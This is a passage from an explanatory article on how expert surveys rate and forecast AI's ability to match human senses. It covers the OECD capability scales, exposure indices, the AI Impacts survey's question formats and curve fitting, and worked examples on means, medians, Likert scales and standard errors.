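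In a real survey, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the method estimates the answers and the raters' habits together, looking for the combination that best explains all the ratings. A rater who usually agrees with the others gets more influence. The method does not use the confidence that experts report.

This works well when raters make mistakes independently, but it can go wrong when most of them share a gap in their knowledge. Suppose a survey on touch includes one specialist in tactile sensors and 20 language researchers who have all read the same outdated article. The specialist will keep disagreeing with the majority, so the method will rate the specialist as unreliable. The "classical method" avoids this problem by testing each expert, but for the less studied senses, a discussion in which the specialist can explain the disagreement may be more useful.

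Duckworth and colleagues found that the weighing also moved tasks' scores towards 1 and 4, compared with simple averages. Their scores are therefore not comparable with averages from another survey, even if the question and answers were identical.

Frühwirt and Duckworth compared the practitioners with the technical experts from the earlier survey. Across 191 healthcare activities, the predicted scores averaged 2.26 for the practitioners and 2.54 for the technical experts. Some activities that rely on sight showed a larger gap:

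| Activity | Practitioners | Technical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose dental conditions | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Analyse test data or images to inform diagnosis | 2.13 | 2.72 |
| Operate on patients to treat conditions | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| Interview clients about their backgrounds and needs | 2.11 | 1.77 |

The table compares the predictions of two models, so it is weak evidence that technical experts overestimated machines wherever the work involved looking at something. The technical experts rated tasks from only a few healthcare occupations, and a model extended their answers to the rest. The practitioners rated activities directly, but their predicted scores all lie between 1.75 and 2.57, so that model hardly distinguishes one activity from another. The technical experts' predicted score for surgery does look far too high, since surgeons controlled the surgical robots of 2019 themselves.

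Practitioners' ratings may also partly reflect what they want. Frühwirt and Duckworth asked how desirable it would be to automate each activity completely, and found a modest correlation of 0.29 between desirability and automatability. They mention personal preference as a possible cause. Examining patients' mouths, teeth and gums was the activity practitioners least wanted to automate. A dentist who dislikes that idea may be quicker to think of reasons a camera couldn't do it.

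### The OECD vision scale

Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead wrote the vision scale in the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. The scale describes each of its five levels in a paragraph, and the table gives shortened versions.

| Level | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performs one task almost perfectly, as long as conditions hardly vary | Reading barcodes or postcodes |
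| 2 | Performs a specialised task despite some changes in lighting, camera position and objects, but still needs carefully prepared conditions | Lane following, face detection |
| 3 | Handles several types of image and more than one subtask, and copes with known kinds of variation | The vision system of a high-end autonomous vehicle |
| 4 | Handles many types of image and large variations, tells similar objects apart, and improves through feedback. Close to human level in the many tasks it performs | A robot assistant in a kitchen |
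| 5 | Matches human vision in all conditions a person might meet, including new ones, and learns to recognise new objects | Understanding varied scenes in real time, as in moving traffic |

The scale mainly measures the range of tasks a machine can do, and accuracy matters much less. A supermarket scanner reads barcodes better than any cashier could, but it is at level 1 because it can do nothing else. Machine vision could therefore be rated level 3 even if machines beat people at many individual tasks. The scale does not show whether a machine can do a specific task, such as spotting cracks in bottles, as well as a human inspector.

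The OECD chose level 3 because it was the highest level at which it found systems that performed robustly. The rating therefore reflects the best systems. A typical system scored lower, even though the OECD had picked applications that worked relatively well. The three applications at level 4 were too few to raise the rating. The component capabilities showed a similar pattern, with about a third at level 2, many others at levels 1 and 3, and a few at level 4 or below level 1.

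The authors saw two main obstacles to a higher level. Systems had trouble with varied and changing surroundings, and they had little ability to reason and adapt while in use. Most relied on a model that stopped learning after training, whereas levels 4 and 5 require a system to improve from feedback. The OECD published the indicators as a beta version because it expected to revise them as the technology changed and more researchers commented. The rating may well be too low by now.

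Raising the rating would not be straightforward, because each level combines several requirements. A chatbot that accepts pictures can discuss microscope slides, machine parts and holiday photographs. That range fits level 4, but if the chatbot doesn't learn from its mistakes while in use, it fails another part of the level 4 description. Two experts who agree about what the chatbot can do might therefore read the scale differently, one rating it at level 4 for its range and the other at level 3 for its lack of learning.

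The examples also overlap. Driving appears at level 2 as lane following, at level 3 as autonomous navigation and at level 5 as interaction with moving traffic. Driverless taxis already carry passengers through busy cities, so an expert who goes by the examples could place them at level 5. One who goes by the description would probably choose level 3, because the taxi's vision system can't sort laundry or read an X-ray. Separate ratings for range of images, robustness, number of tasks and learning would avoid this ambiguity but would require four times as many questions.

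The indicators cover the other senses in less detail. The language scale includes speech and text among the "modalities" a system may handle. Level 1 systems process only text, and level 4 systems handle every modality. A system's ability to understand speech can therefore affect its language level, but the scale doesn't rate how faint a sound the system can hear or whether it can locate the sound's source.

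Several levels of the manipulation scale involve touch. Robots at level 2, where the OECD placed the best systems, struggle with elastic or slippery materials. At level 3 they can handle delicate materials and apply force as instructed, and at level 4 they can adjust the force moderately as they work. This fits Lassebie's comment that pushing with the right force is hard for robots.

### Rating several dates on one scale

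The OECD's levels and Duckworth and colleagues' ratings describe machines at the time of the study. An organiser can turn such a scale into a forecast by asking experts to apply it to future dates as well. In the survey behind *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), participants estimated what percentage of human tasks could feasibly be automated at the time, five years later and ten years later. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%.

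These percentages cover human tasks of every kind, so they don't show whether the participants expected AI to improve faster at sight than at touch. The participants also gave single estimates without ranges, so readers can't tell a confident 60% from a guess.

A version for the senses would have experts rate the eleven O\*NET abilities that take in information, each for three dates. This makes 33 ratings, which is manageable. The choice of scale matters more for forecasts than for ratings of the present. If an expert rates colour discrimination as "completely automatable" today, the rating can't rise any further, so the forecast will show no progress even if the expert expects machines to distinguish ten times as many shades by 2036. An expert who foresees this problem may give a lower rating for today to leave room.

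Forecasts are easier to check when the rating scale describes each level. If an expert predicts that machine vision will reach level 4 by 2031, others can compare the machines of 2031 with the description of level 4, although they may disagree about borderline cases. A prediction that technology will "mostly" replicate night vision by 2031 is harder to check, because someone first has to establish what the expert meant by "mostly".

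### Ratings of relatedness

Indices of how exposed each occupation is to a technology often rely on ratings of how related the technology is to human abilities, not how well it performs them. *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023) explains how Felten, Raj and Seamans built a widely used index of this kind. For each of nine AI applications, 200 online gig workers said whether the application could be used for a given ability, such as image recognition for near vision. The share who said yes was used as the strength of the link between the application and the ability.

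If 150 of the 200 workers say yes, the link between image recognition and near vision is 0.75. This is the share of workers who saw a connection. It does not mean that image recognition is 75% as good as human near vision, and the workers did not need to know how good image recognition was.

The index then multiplies each link by the application's progress score and adds up the results for all nine applications. Suppose image recognition has a progress score of 0.4. It contributes 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 to near vision. If only 100 workers connect it with night vision, it contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to that ability. Because both calculations use the same progress score, image recognition would still raise the night vision score even if all its progress had come from photographs taken in daylight.

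Using this index, Green reports that AI "made the most progress in replicating human performance" between 2010 and 2015 in information ordering, memorisation and perceptual speed, with abilities related to strength coming last. The method doesn't support such a strong description, because it combines measured progress in a few applications with popular opinion about where those applications might be useful, without measuring how well machines perform the abilities themselves. The published scores are also rescaled so that the lowest ability gets 0 and the highest gets 1. AI may therefore have made some progress on the ability scored 0, and may not have caught up with people on the one scored 1.

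The robotics index by Sartor and colleagues does not include progress. Their language model rated each pair of robot capability and human ability 20 times from 0 to 4, five times in each of four roles: a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. Dividing the average by 4 gives a score between 0 and 1. Repeating the question reduces random variation, but the answers are not independent because they all come from one model, so Sartor and colleagues also checked the scores against a survey of people.

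"Dexterous and in-hand manipulation" correctly got the maximum relatedness score of 1 for its link with finger dexterity, because the two descriptions refer to nearly the same thing. This is consistent with the OECD placing robots at only level 2 out of 5 for manipulation, since the relatedness score is based on the descriptions and the OECD level on what machines can do. If someone invented a perfect robot hand, the OECD level would have to rise, but the relatedness score would stay at 1.

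Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound on where robots could affect work if the technology fulfils its promise. They contrast it with a 2026 index by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, who scored whether robots that developers had already demonstrated could perform each physical task. That index does rate performance, and it should change as robots improve.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* is also based on performance. It compares AI's level on each of the nine capability scales with the level an occupation requires, and summarises the differences in an AI Capability Gap index. In the simplest case, if a job requires level 4 vision and AI is at level 3, the gap is one level. A low index value means that AI is close to what the job requires, so the job is potentially more exposed.

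The smallest gaps were in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest were in jobs that need complex decisions, responsibility and an understanding of other people. These gaps depend on all nine scales, so evidence about sight has to come from the vision scale alone. An office job that needs little eyesight can have a small overall gap even if machine vision is poor.

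## Asking for years and probabilities

An organiser can ask experts when machines will reach a milestone, or how likely they are to reach it by a certain year, instead of asking for ratings. The main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was the third round, after those in 2016 and 2022, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth in 2024.

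The first wave of the survey went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted responded. The survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when it covered six publication venues.

### Milestones that involve seeing or hearing

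In 2016, 33 people answered the item on transcribing speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment". Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this within 7.8 years, by early 2024. Several other milestones depend on sight or hearing, but none depends on a sense alone.

| Milestone | Sense | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films | Hearing | Learning a language |
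| Provide phone banking as well as a human operator | Hearing | Conversation and knowledge of the bank |
| Recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture | Sight | Learning from a single example |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | Sight | Forming new categories |
| Build a 3D model from a short video and show the scene from a new angle | Sight | Filling in what the camera missed |
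| Beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2 at least half the time, given a video of the screen | Sight | Strategy |

Assembling LEGO sets and running a race through city streets also require sight, but like folding laundry, they depend on the robot's body too. Two more milestones involve sound, but people rather than the machine do the listening. The machine must read a text aloud, or write a song in a famous artist's style, so well that experienced listeners cannot tell the difference. No milestone involves smell or taste.

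Each respondent saw only four tasks, chosen at random. The 2023 survey had 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Mostly different people gave the estimates for the speech task and the picture tasks, so part of any difference between those estimates may be due to who answered.

### Two ways to ask

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the full questionnaire for that wave, uses the same two formats as the 2023 survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent gets one format at random and keeps it for the whole survey.

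Both formats should lead to the same forecast. Someone who thinks the speech task has an even chance of being feasible within 10 years should write "10" in one format and "50%" in the other. In practice, the answers differ considerably. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw 2023 answers to a question about when machines will outperform people at every task. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median, or middle, answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the question asked about 40 years.

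That question concerns AI as a whole, but AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the fixed-years format also produced later forecasts for most of the individual tasks and occupations. The format had the same effect in earlier trials on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so the effect isn't limited to AI researchers.

Nobody has established which format is more accurate. Naming 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest to respondents that these are reasonable times to wait. These horizons can also be too long to distinguish forecasts for perception tasks, which experts often expect to be feasible soon. An expert who thinks a task will almost certainly be feasible in two years and one who thinks it will take eight could both answer 100% for all three horizons. Horizons of 2, 5 and 10 years would separate them.

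The fixed-years format is also easier to misunderstand. The chance of success within 20 years cannot be lower than the chance within 10, since the first 10 years are part of the 20, but Grace and colleagues excluded answers from 206 people in 2023 because their probabilities fell for later dates. Some of these people's probabilities added up to exactly 100%, so they had probably divided 100% among the three dates. In the fixed-probabilities format, some people made the less harmful mistake of writing a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, such as 10, and the researchers corrected those answers.

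### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

Either format gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To combine them, the researchers turn each person's three pairs into a curve, F_i(t), which is the probability, according to person i, that the task will be feasible within t years. The curve starts at 0 and never falls.

They use the curve of the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers. One, the shape, determines whether the probability starts rising at once or after a delay. The other, the scale, stretches the curve over a shorter or longer time. If the shape is 2 and the scale is s years, the formula is:

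> F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

Suppose an expert gives the speech task a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5 and 90% within 15. With a shape of 2 and a scale of 3 years, the curve gives 14%, 50% and 96%. The errors are about 0.04, 0 and 0.06, and their squares add up to roughly 0.006. A computer tries other shapes and scales to make this sum as small as possible, a method called least squares.

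The sum will not reach zero for this expert, because a gamma curve that passes exactly through the first two answers reaches 90% after about 10 years, not 15. The fitted curve is therefore a compromise, and the expert never gets to see it or object to it.

### Averaging the curves

The group's forecast for any year is the average of the individual probabilities for that year:

> F(t) = (1/n) Σ F_i(t)

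Here n is the number of experts, and Σ means adding up all their values. If three experts give the speech task chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for year 10, the mean is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.47. The median is 0.5, the middle expert's answer. Calculating the mean for every year gives a curve for the whole group. The published date is usually the year this curve reaches 50%, which in the example would be soon after year 10.

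That date differs from the average of the experts' own dates. Suppose the three experts think the chance will reach 50% after 5, 10 and 30 years. The average is 15 years, but the group's curve would reach 50% around year 11. The gap becomes huge if someone answers "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100,000,000 years in 2023. In Adamczewski's figures for the automation of all occupations, the mean number of years until a 50% chance is about 784,000, while the median is 70. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because someone who says "never" contributes a 0 for every relevant year.

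Curves also make it possible to combine the two formats, which the raw answers do not. The 2016 researchers averaged over both because the forecasting literature gave no clear reason to prefer either. That is reasonable, but it can hide a large difference. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 24 years, but the figure was 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format. A survey about the senses that used only one format could therefore get a very different date from one that used both, even if it asked the same experts.

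### All tasks and all occupations

The survey's best-known wording effect is larger still. In 2016, some respondents forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues found that the combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations.

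These dates are forecasts for AI in general, not sight or hearing specifically, but they matter here because they are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three waves it was more than 60 years later.

Curve fitting did not create the gap. AI Impacts also published the plain medians for 2016, without any curves. In the fixed-probabilities format they were:

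| What machines can do | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Surgeon's job | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| AI researcher's job | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| A job that the respondent thinks will be among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| All occupations | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| All tasks | 15 | 40 | 100 |

The medians still differ by 50 years. Respondents even put AI research, a single occupation, 10 years later than all tasks.

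Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause, but one of several possibilities they suggest is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. According to Adamczewski, the 2023 curve for tasks reaches 80% in 2110. The curve for occupations is at about 50% that year. For disruption alone to explain the gap, respondents would have to see a chance of roughly 40% that a disaster would hold AI back until then. Some respondents may be that pessimistic, but it's hard to believe that the typical one is.

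Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". This would matter for a survey of the senses, since anyone who pictures only office tasks leaves out most uses of sight and touch. But the answers give this suggestion little support. Surgery takes good eyesight and steady hands, and respondents expected machines to be able to do it 20 years before they could do AI research. In 2023, the jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by science, and few of these jobs depend on physical skill.

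People may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although they were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible. Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether this happened, but respondents' optional written comments might help.

The most convincing explanation is the order of the questions. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents considered four particular jobs, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen. Their median forecasts for that job and for all occupations are almost identical, which makes sense because machines can do all occupations only once they can do the hardest one. Respondents who answered about tasks were not asked to think of the hardest task, and may have pictured an ordinary one.

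A separate survey fits this explanation. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* summarises a poll in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked when a computer might carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. The median dates for an even chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts, close to the 2057 implied by the median answer for all tasks in 2016. Mentioning professions therefore does not by itself push forecasts into the next century. Walsh's question is easier, though, since "most" professions need not include the hardest, and matching a "typical" human is a lower standard. A direct test would be to ask some respondents to name the hardest task before they date all tasks, and to ask others about all occupations without any warm-up.

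Organisers of a survey on hearing would face the same problem. An expert who has just thought about following one voice in a crowded bar will probably give a later date for "human-level hearing" than one who has thought about dictation. Randomly varying the examples would show the size of the effect.

### Criticism of the analysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and criticised several of the choices behind the published dates. Adamczewski objected that nobody had justified the gamma curve, which cannot generally pass through three points, and that least squares treats an error of 10 percentage points as equally serious at every probability. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

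He tried a measure of error that penalises such mistakes more heavily, and flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the group's forecast much, which is reassuring for the published dates but not for studies of individual experts. A researcher comparing speech specialists with vision specialists might have only a dozen curves in each group, so a few bad fits could matter.

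He also preferred the median of the experts' probabilities to the mean, though he had very little confidence that it was better. His other main complaint was about how earlier charts presented the results. They showed a sample of individual curves and a narrow band around the average. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of experts' opinions, which is far wider.

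His most debatable proposal is to merge the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. He argues that readers will remember only one number. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. He also points out that the original researchers already merge two question formats that produce different answers.

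This last argument is fair, but the two formats ask about the same event, while "all tasks" and "all occupations" may mean different things to the people answering. A merged date of 2073 is neither group's answer, and it hides the most useful finding, which is how strongly the result depends on the wording. Merging would be worse for the senses, because an average of the dates for transcribing speech and locating sounds would not describe either ability.

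AI Impacts published the reanalysis on its blog in December 2024, along with open-source code that it plans to use for later waves. The journal article on the 2023 survey appeared ten months later but still kept the gamma curve, the mean and the separate forecasts for tasks and occupations. Keeping the curve is easy to defend, since changing it would have made almost no difference and the earlier waves had used it too. The article also shows the forecast for all tasks separately for each format, so readers can see how much the forecasts differ.

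### Dates and ratings

Asking for dates at several probabilities shows how sure an expert is. Two experts may both give AI an even chance of doing the speech task within 5 years, but one might put the 10% and 90% points at 3 and 7 years and the other at 1 and 60. If both had instead rated the technology as "mostly" able to do the task, their ratings would not show this difference. Years also mean the same thing for every sense, whereas level 3 for vision and level 3 for manipulation have separate descriptions.

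Different kinds of answer may not be interchangeable, even when both are percentages. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique from November 2025, concerns a panel of experts who forecast AI progress in general. The organisers asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, and they reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its wording.

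Converting a rating into a date requires an assumption about speed. Answers to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI can supply one, because respondents say how long they have worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area has covered in that time. Suppose a speech researcher has worked for 6 years and answers 30%. That is 5 percentage points a year, so at the same pace the remaining 70% would take another 14 years.

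But 60% of the respondents in 2023 said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. If the speech researcher's area covered 10% of the distance in the first three years and 20% in the next three, and keeps up the faster pace, the remaining 70% will take only 10.5 years. If the last part consists of rare accents and very noisy rooms, the remaining 70% may take much longer than 14 years.

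Converting years into a percentage requires the same assumption about the pace of progress. If an expert says only that they expect human-level hearing in 14 years, steady progress of 5 percentage points a year implies that machines are 30% of the way there. At the faster pace, they would be only about 7% of the way.

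## Means, medians and disagreement

A survey's organisers have every expert's answer to each question, but most readers see only an average and perhaps a figure for how much the experts differed. A small invented example shows how to calculate these figures and how they can mislead.

In this invented example, ten experts rate how machines will compare with people, on a scale from 1 (far below people) to 5 (matching people). The table lists their ratings from lowest to highest.

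| Question | Invented ratings |
|---|---|
| Depth perception by 2030 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Depth perception by 2040 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Smell by 2030 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Colour discrimination by 2030 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 |

### Calculating the average and the spread

The mean, x̄, is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of experts, n:

> x̄ = (1/n) Σ x_i

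The ten ratings for depth perception by 2030 add up to 32, so the mean is 3.2. The median is the middle rating, which for ten ratings is halfway between the fifth and sixth in order of size. Both are 3, so the median is 3.

The standard deviation, s, measures how far the ratings typically lie from the mean:

> s = √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² ÷ (n − 1) )

The rating of 1 is 2.2 below the mean, so it adds 2.2 squared, or 4.84. Each 2 adds 1.44, each 3 adds 0.04, each 4 adds 0.64 and each 5 adds 3.24, for a total of 15.6. Dividing by 9 gives 1.73, and the square root of that is 1.32.

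The formula divides by 9 because the ten distances from the mean are not independent. As *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* points out, anyone who knows the mean and nine of the values can work out the tenth. Dividing by 10 would give 1.25, which is a little too low as an estimate for the wider group of experts.

The interquartile range is the distance between the quartiles, the points one quarter (Q1) and three quarters (Q3) of the way up the list:

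> interquartile range = Q3 − Q1

A simple way to find the quartiles is to split the ordered list in two and take the median of each half. For depth perception by 2030, the lower half is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and the upper half is 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, so the quartiles are 2 and 4 and the interquartile range is 2. Many spreadsheets use a different rule, which would give an interquartile range of 1.75. With so few ratings, two analysts can publish different ranges for the same answers.

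| Question | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth perception by 2030 | 3.2 | 3 | 1.32 | 2 |
| Depth perception by 2040 | 4.0 | 4 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Smell by 2030 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.76 | 4 |
| Colour discrimination by 2030 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.47 | 0 |

### The same average for different opinions

Smell and colour discrimination both have a median rating of 3, so a report that gave only averages would make them look the same. For colour, 3 is a fair summary, because eight of the ten experts chose it. No expert chose 3 for smell, where the median is the midpoint between a 2 and a 4. Five experts expect machines to be well behind people at smell, and five expect machines to come close to people or match them.

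The two groups may have pictured different machines, such as a detector tuned to one gas and a device that can tell what a neighbour is cooking. An organiser who looks only at the averages would have no reason to ask whether they did. The standard deviation of 1.76 strongly suggests a split, since the highest possible value for ten ratings on this scale is 2.11, when five experts answer 1 and five answer 5. But the organiser would need to look at the individual ratings to see that none fall in the middle.

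This pattern appears in real surveys too. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities AI researchers gave that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2080 and by 2100, and found one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. That question was about AI as a whole, but answers about the senses could split the same way.

The interquartile range can also hide disagreement, because it ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the ratings. For colour discrimination it is 0, although two of the ten experts disagreed with the rest. Ignoring extreme answers is useful when they are careless, but less so when one of them comes from the only person in the group who builds colour sensors.

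The top of the scale causes a different problem, because it can make agreement seem to grow when it hasn't. The standard deviation for depth perception falls from 1.32 for 2030 to 1.05 for 2040. This would happen if every expert simply expected machines to gain one point in those ten years. Without an upper limit, the ratings for 2040 would be 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the standard deviation would still be 1.32. Because the scale stops at 5, the two most optimistic experts would have to answer 5 again, which gives exactly the list in the table.

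The interquartile range stays at 2 here, but it would also shrink if more experts chose the highest answer. An organiser can guard against this by reporting how many experts chose that answer (two for 2030 and four for 2040) or by adding answers above human level. The spread can also shrink for other reasons, such as experts seeing each other's answers in a Delphi survey.

### The dispute over averaging ratings

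Some statisticians would object to the means in the table, because the numbers from 1 to 5 are only labels for ordered answers. Jamieson (2004), in *Likert scales*, a commentary for researchers in medical education, argues that the steps between such answers cannot be assumed to be equal. Jamieson recommends reporting the median, the most common answer or the percentage of people who chose each answer, and adds that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". A researcher who wants to use the mean should be able to name the unit that the numbers are in. An error in judging distance can be given in centimetres, but a rating of 3 for depth perception has no unit.

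Geoff Norman defends the mean in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*. Norman cites studies going back to the 1930s which found that common tests based on means still work well with ordered answers, small samples and data that do not follow a bell curve. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* summarises the more cautious view that such tests are acceptable if each group has at least five to ten observations and the data are roughly bell-shaped. The invented survey has enough raters, but its ratings for smell are far from bell-shaped.

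The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Norman's evidence is about whether a statistical test gives the right result for a difference or a correlation. It does not show how good a machine with an average rating of 3.2 is.

Changing the size of the steps shows where the objection matters. If the last step, from nearly matching people to matching them, is three times as big as the others, a 5 should count as 7. The mean for smell then rises to 3.6, while the mean for colour discrimination stays at 3.0. If the first step is three times as big instead, a 1 should count as −1, and the mean for smell falls to 2.4. Which ability has the higher mean therefore depends on the step sizes, which nobody has measured.

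Depth perception is a safer case, at least for the direction of the change. Counting each 5 as 7 gives means of 3.6 for 2030 and 4.8 for 2040, so the gain grows from 0.8 to 1.2. But the 2040 mean stays higher whatever the size of the steps between ratings, because each rating in the 2040 list is at least as high as the one in the same place in the 2030 list.

### Models for ordered answers

An alternative is a statistical model that does not assume equal steps. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) explains three ways that treating ordered answers as plain numbers can go wrong. The steps may be unequal, answers may pile up at one end of the scale, and the opinions behind the answers may vary more in one group than in another. The resulting errors can reverse which of two groups appears to have the higher rating, and averaging the answers to several questions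 does not remove them.

The most common kind of ordinal model assumes that each expert has an opinion somewhere on a continuous hidden scale, and that cut-off points divide this scale into the five possible answers. If opinions follow a bell curve, the chance of rating k is:

> P(rating = k) = Φ(τ_k) − Φ(τ_(k−1))

Here τ_k is the cut-off between ratings k and k + 1, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. (For the lowest rating the second term is 0, and for the highest the first term is 1.)

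In the invented ratings, one expert in ten rated depth perception by 2030 a 1. Since 10% of a standard bell curve lies below −1.28, the first cut-off is −1.28. Three in ten answered 2 or lower, which puts the second cut-off at −0.52. The same calculation puts the other two at 0.25 and 0.84. The answer 3 therefore covers 0.78 on the hidden scale and the answer 4 only 0.59, so the steps are not equal.

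For 2040, one expert in ten answered 2 or lower. If the cut-offs stay where they were, the curve has to move up by 0.76 to produce that share. It has to move up by 0.78 to produce the share for 3 or lower, and by 0.59 for 4 or lower. A single move of about 0.7 fits all three shares reasonably well without narrowing the curve. Under this model, the smaller standard deviation in 2040 therefore reflects the limit of the scale rather than the growing agreement it suggested.

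The simple model for ordered ratings assumes that opinions follow a single bell curve, which is a poor description of opinions about smell. It also assumes that all experts place their cut-offs at the same points, although one person's "4" may be another's "3". Models that estimate cut-offs for each expert exist, but they need many answers per person. Even with shared cut-offs, estimating four of them from ten ratings is close to guesswork. Larger surveys are better suited to ordered models, and Frühwirt and Duckworth adapted their statistical model to ordered answers.

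Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that researchers who treat the ratings as plain numbers have no sure way to detect the errors, and they recommend ordinal models like those described above. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) is less strict. It advises researchers to check whether the assumptions behind an analysis are plausible, instead of following the psychologist S. S. Stevens's list of permitted analyses for each type of scale.

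For a small survey about the senses, the best and easiest remedy is to publish how many experts chose each answer. That takes five numbers per question, and readers who accept means can calculate them from the counts.

### How little ten raters establish

Another ten experts would have given different ratings and a different mean. The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary from one such group to the next:

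> standard error = s ÷ √n

For depth perception by 2030, the standard error of the mean is 1.32 ÷ √10 = 0.42, where 1.32 is the standard deviation and 10 is the number of ratings. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that the standard deviation describes how much the individual values vary, while the standard error describes how precisely the survey measures their mean. The mean plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95% confidence interval. If many groups of experts took the survey and an interval were calculated this way for each group, about 95% of the intervals would contain the mean for the whole field.

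Here the interval runs from 2.4 to 4.0. (For a group of ten, a more exact calculation uses 2.26 standard errors and gives 2.3 to 4.1.) Ten ratings are too few to show whether experts across the field expect machines in 2030 to be, on average, below the middle of the scale or only one step short of human level.

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of experts, so halving it takes four times as many. To measure the mean to within 0.2 points either way, an organiser would need about 174 experts, and may be unable to find that many specialists in machine smell who are willing to answer.

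The comparison between 2030 and 2040 is more reliable than either mean, because the same ten experts rated both dates. If they kept the same order, eight raised their rating by one point and two stayed at 5. The average rise is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.13. If two separate groups of ten had given the same ratings, the standard error would be 0.53, and the interval would include zero.

The split over smell is also less certain than it looks. Even if a fifth of all specialists would answer 3, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of including none of them. An organiser who gets no ratings in the middle of the scale should talk to the experts before reporting that the field is split into two camps.

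All these calculations assume that the organisers picked the experts at random. The standard error does not reflect biased recruitment or gaps in knowledge that the whole field shares, however many experts take part.

A large survey can estimate the mean precisely even when the experts disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the average answer about "rapid progress" in AI was 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.1% to 23.7%, but the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 10% to 30%. By the usual formula, that much spread among 339 experts would normally give an interval about twice as wide, which would still cover only a small part of the experts' opinions. Readers can mistake such an interval for the range of opinions, as with the charts that Adamczewski criticised. Habibzadeh complains that many authors report the standard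 error in order to make their data look less variable.

### The MIT survey of 2017

A survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) appears to contain the opposite mix-up. In March 2017, MIT IDE put 16 questions to people attending its AI conference. *Survey Gives Shape to the Future of AI* (MIT IDE, 2017) describes them as "thought leaders, CEOs, and researchers", so the group was much broader than AI specialists. *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Conference* (Aeppel, 2017) calls the survey informal. It had 140 respondents, and the opening speaker had an audience of about 300.

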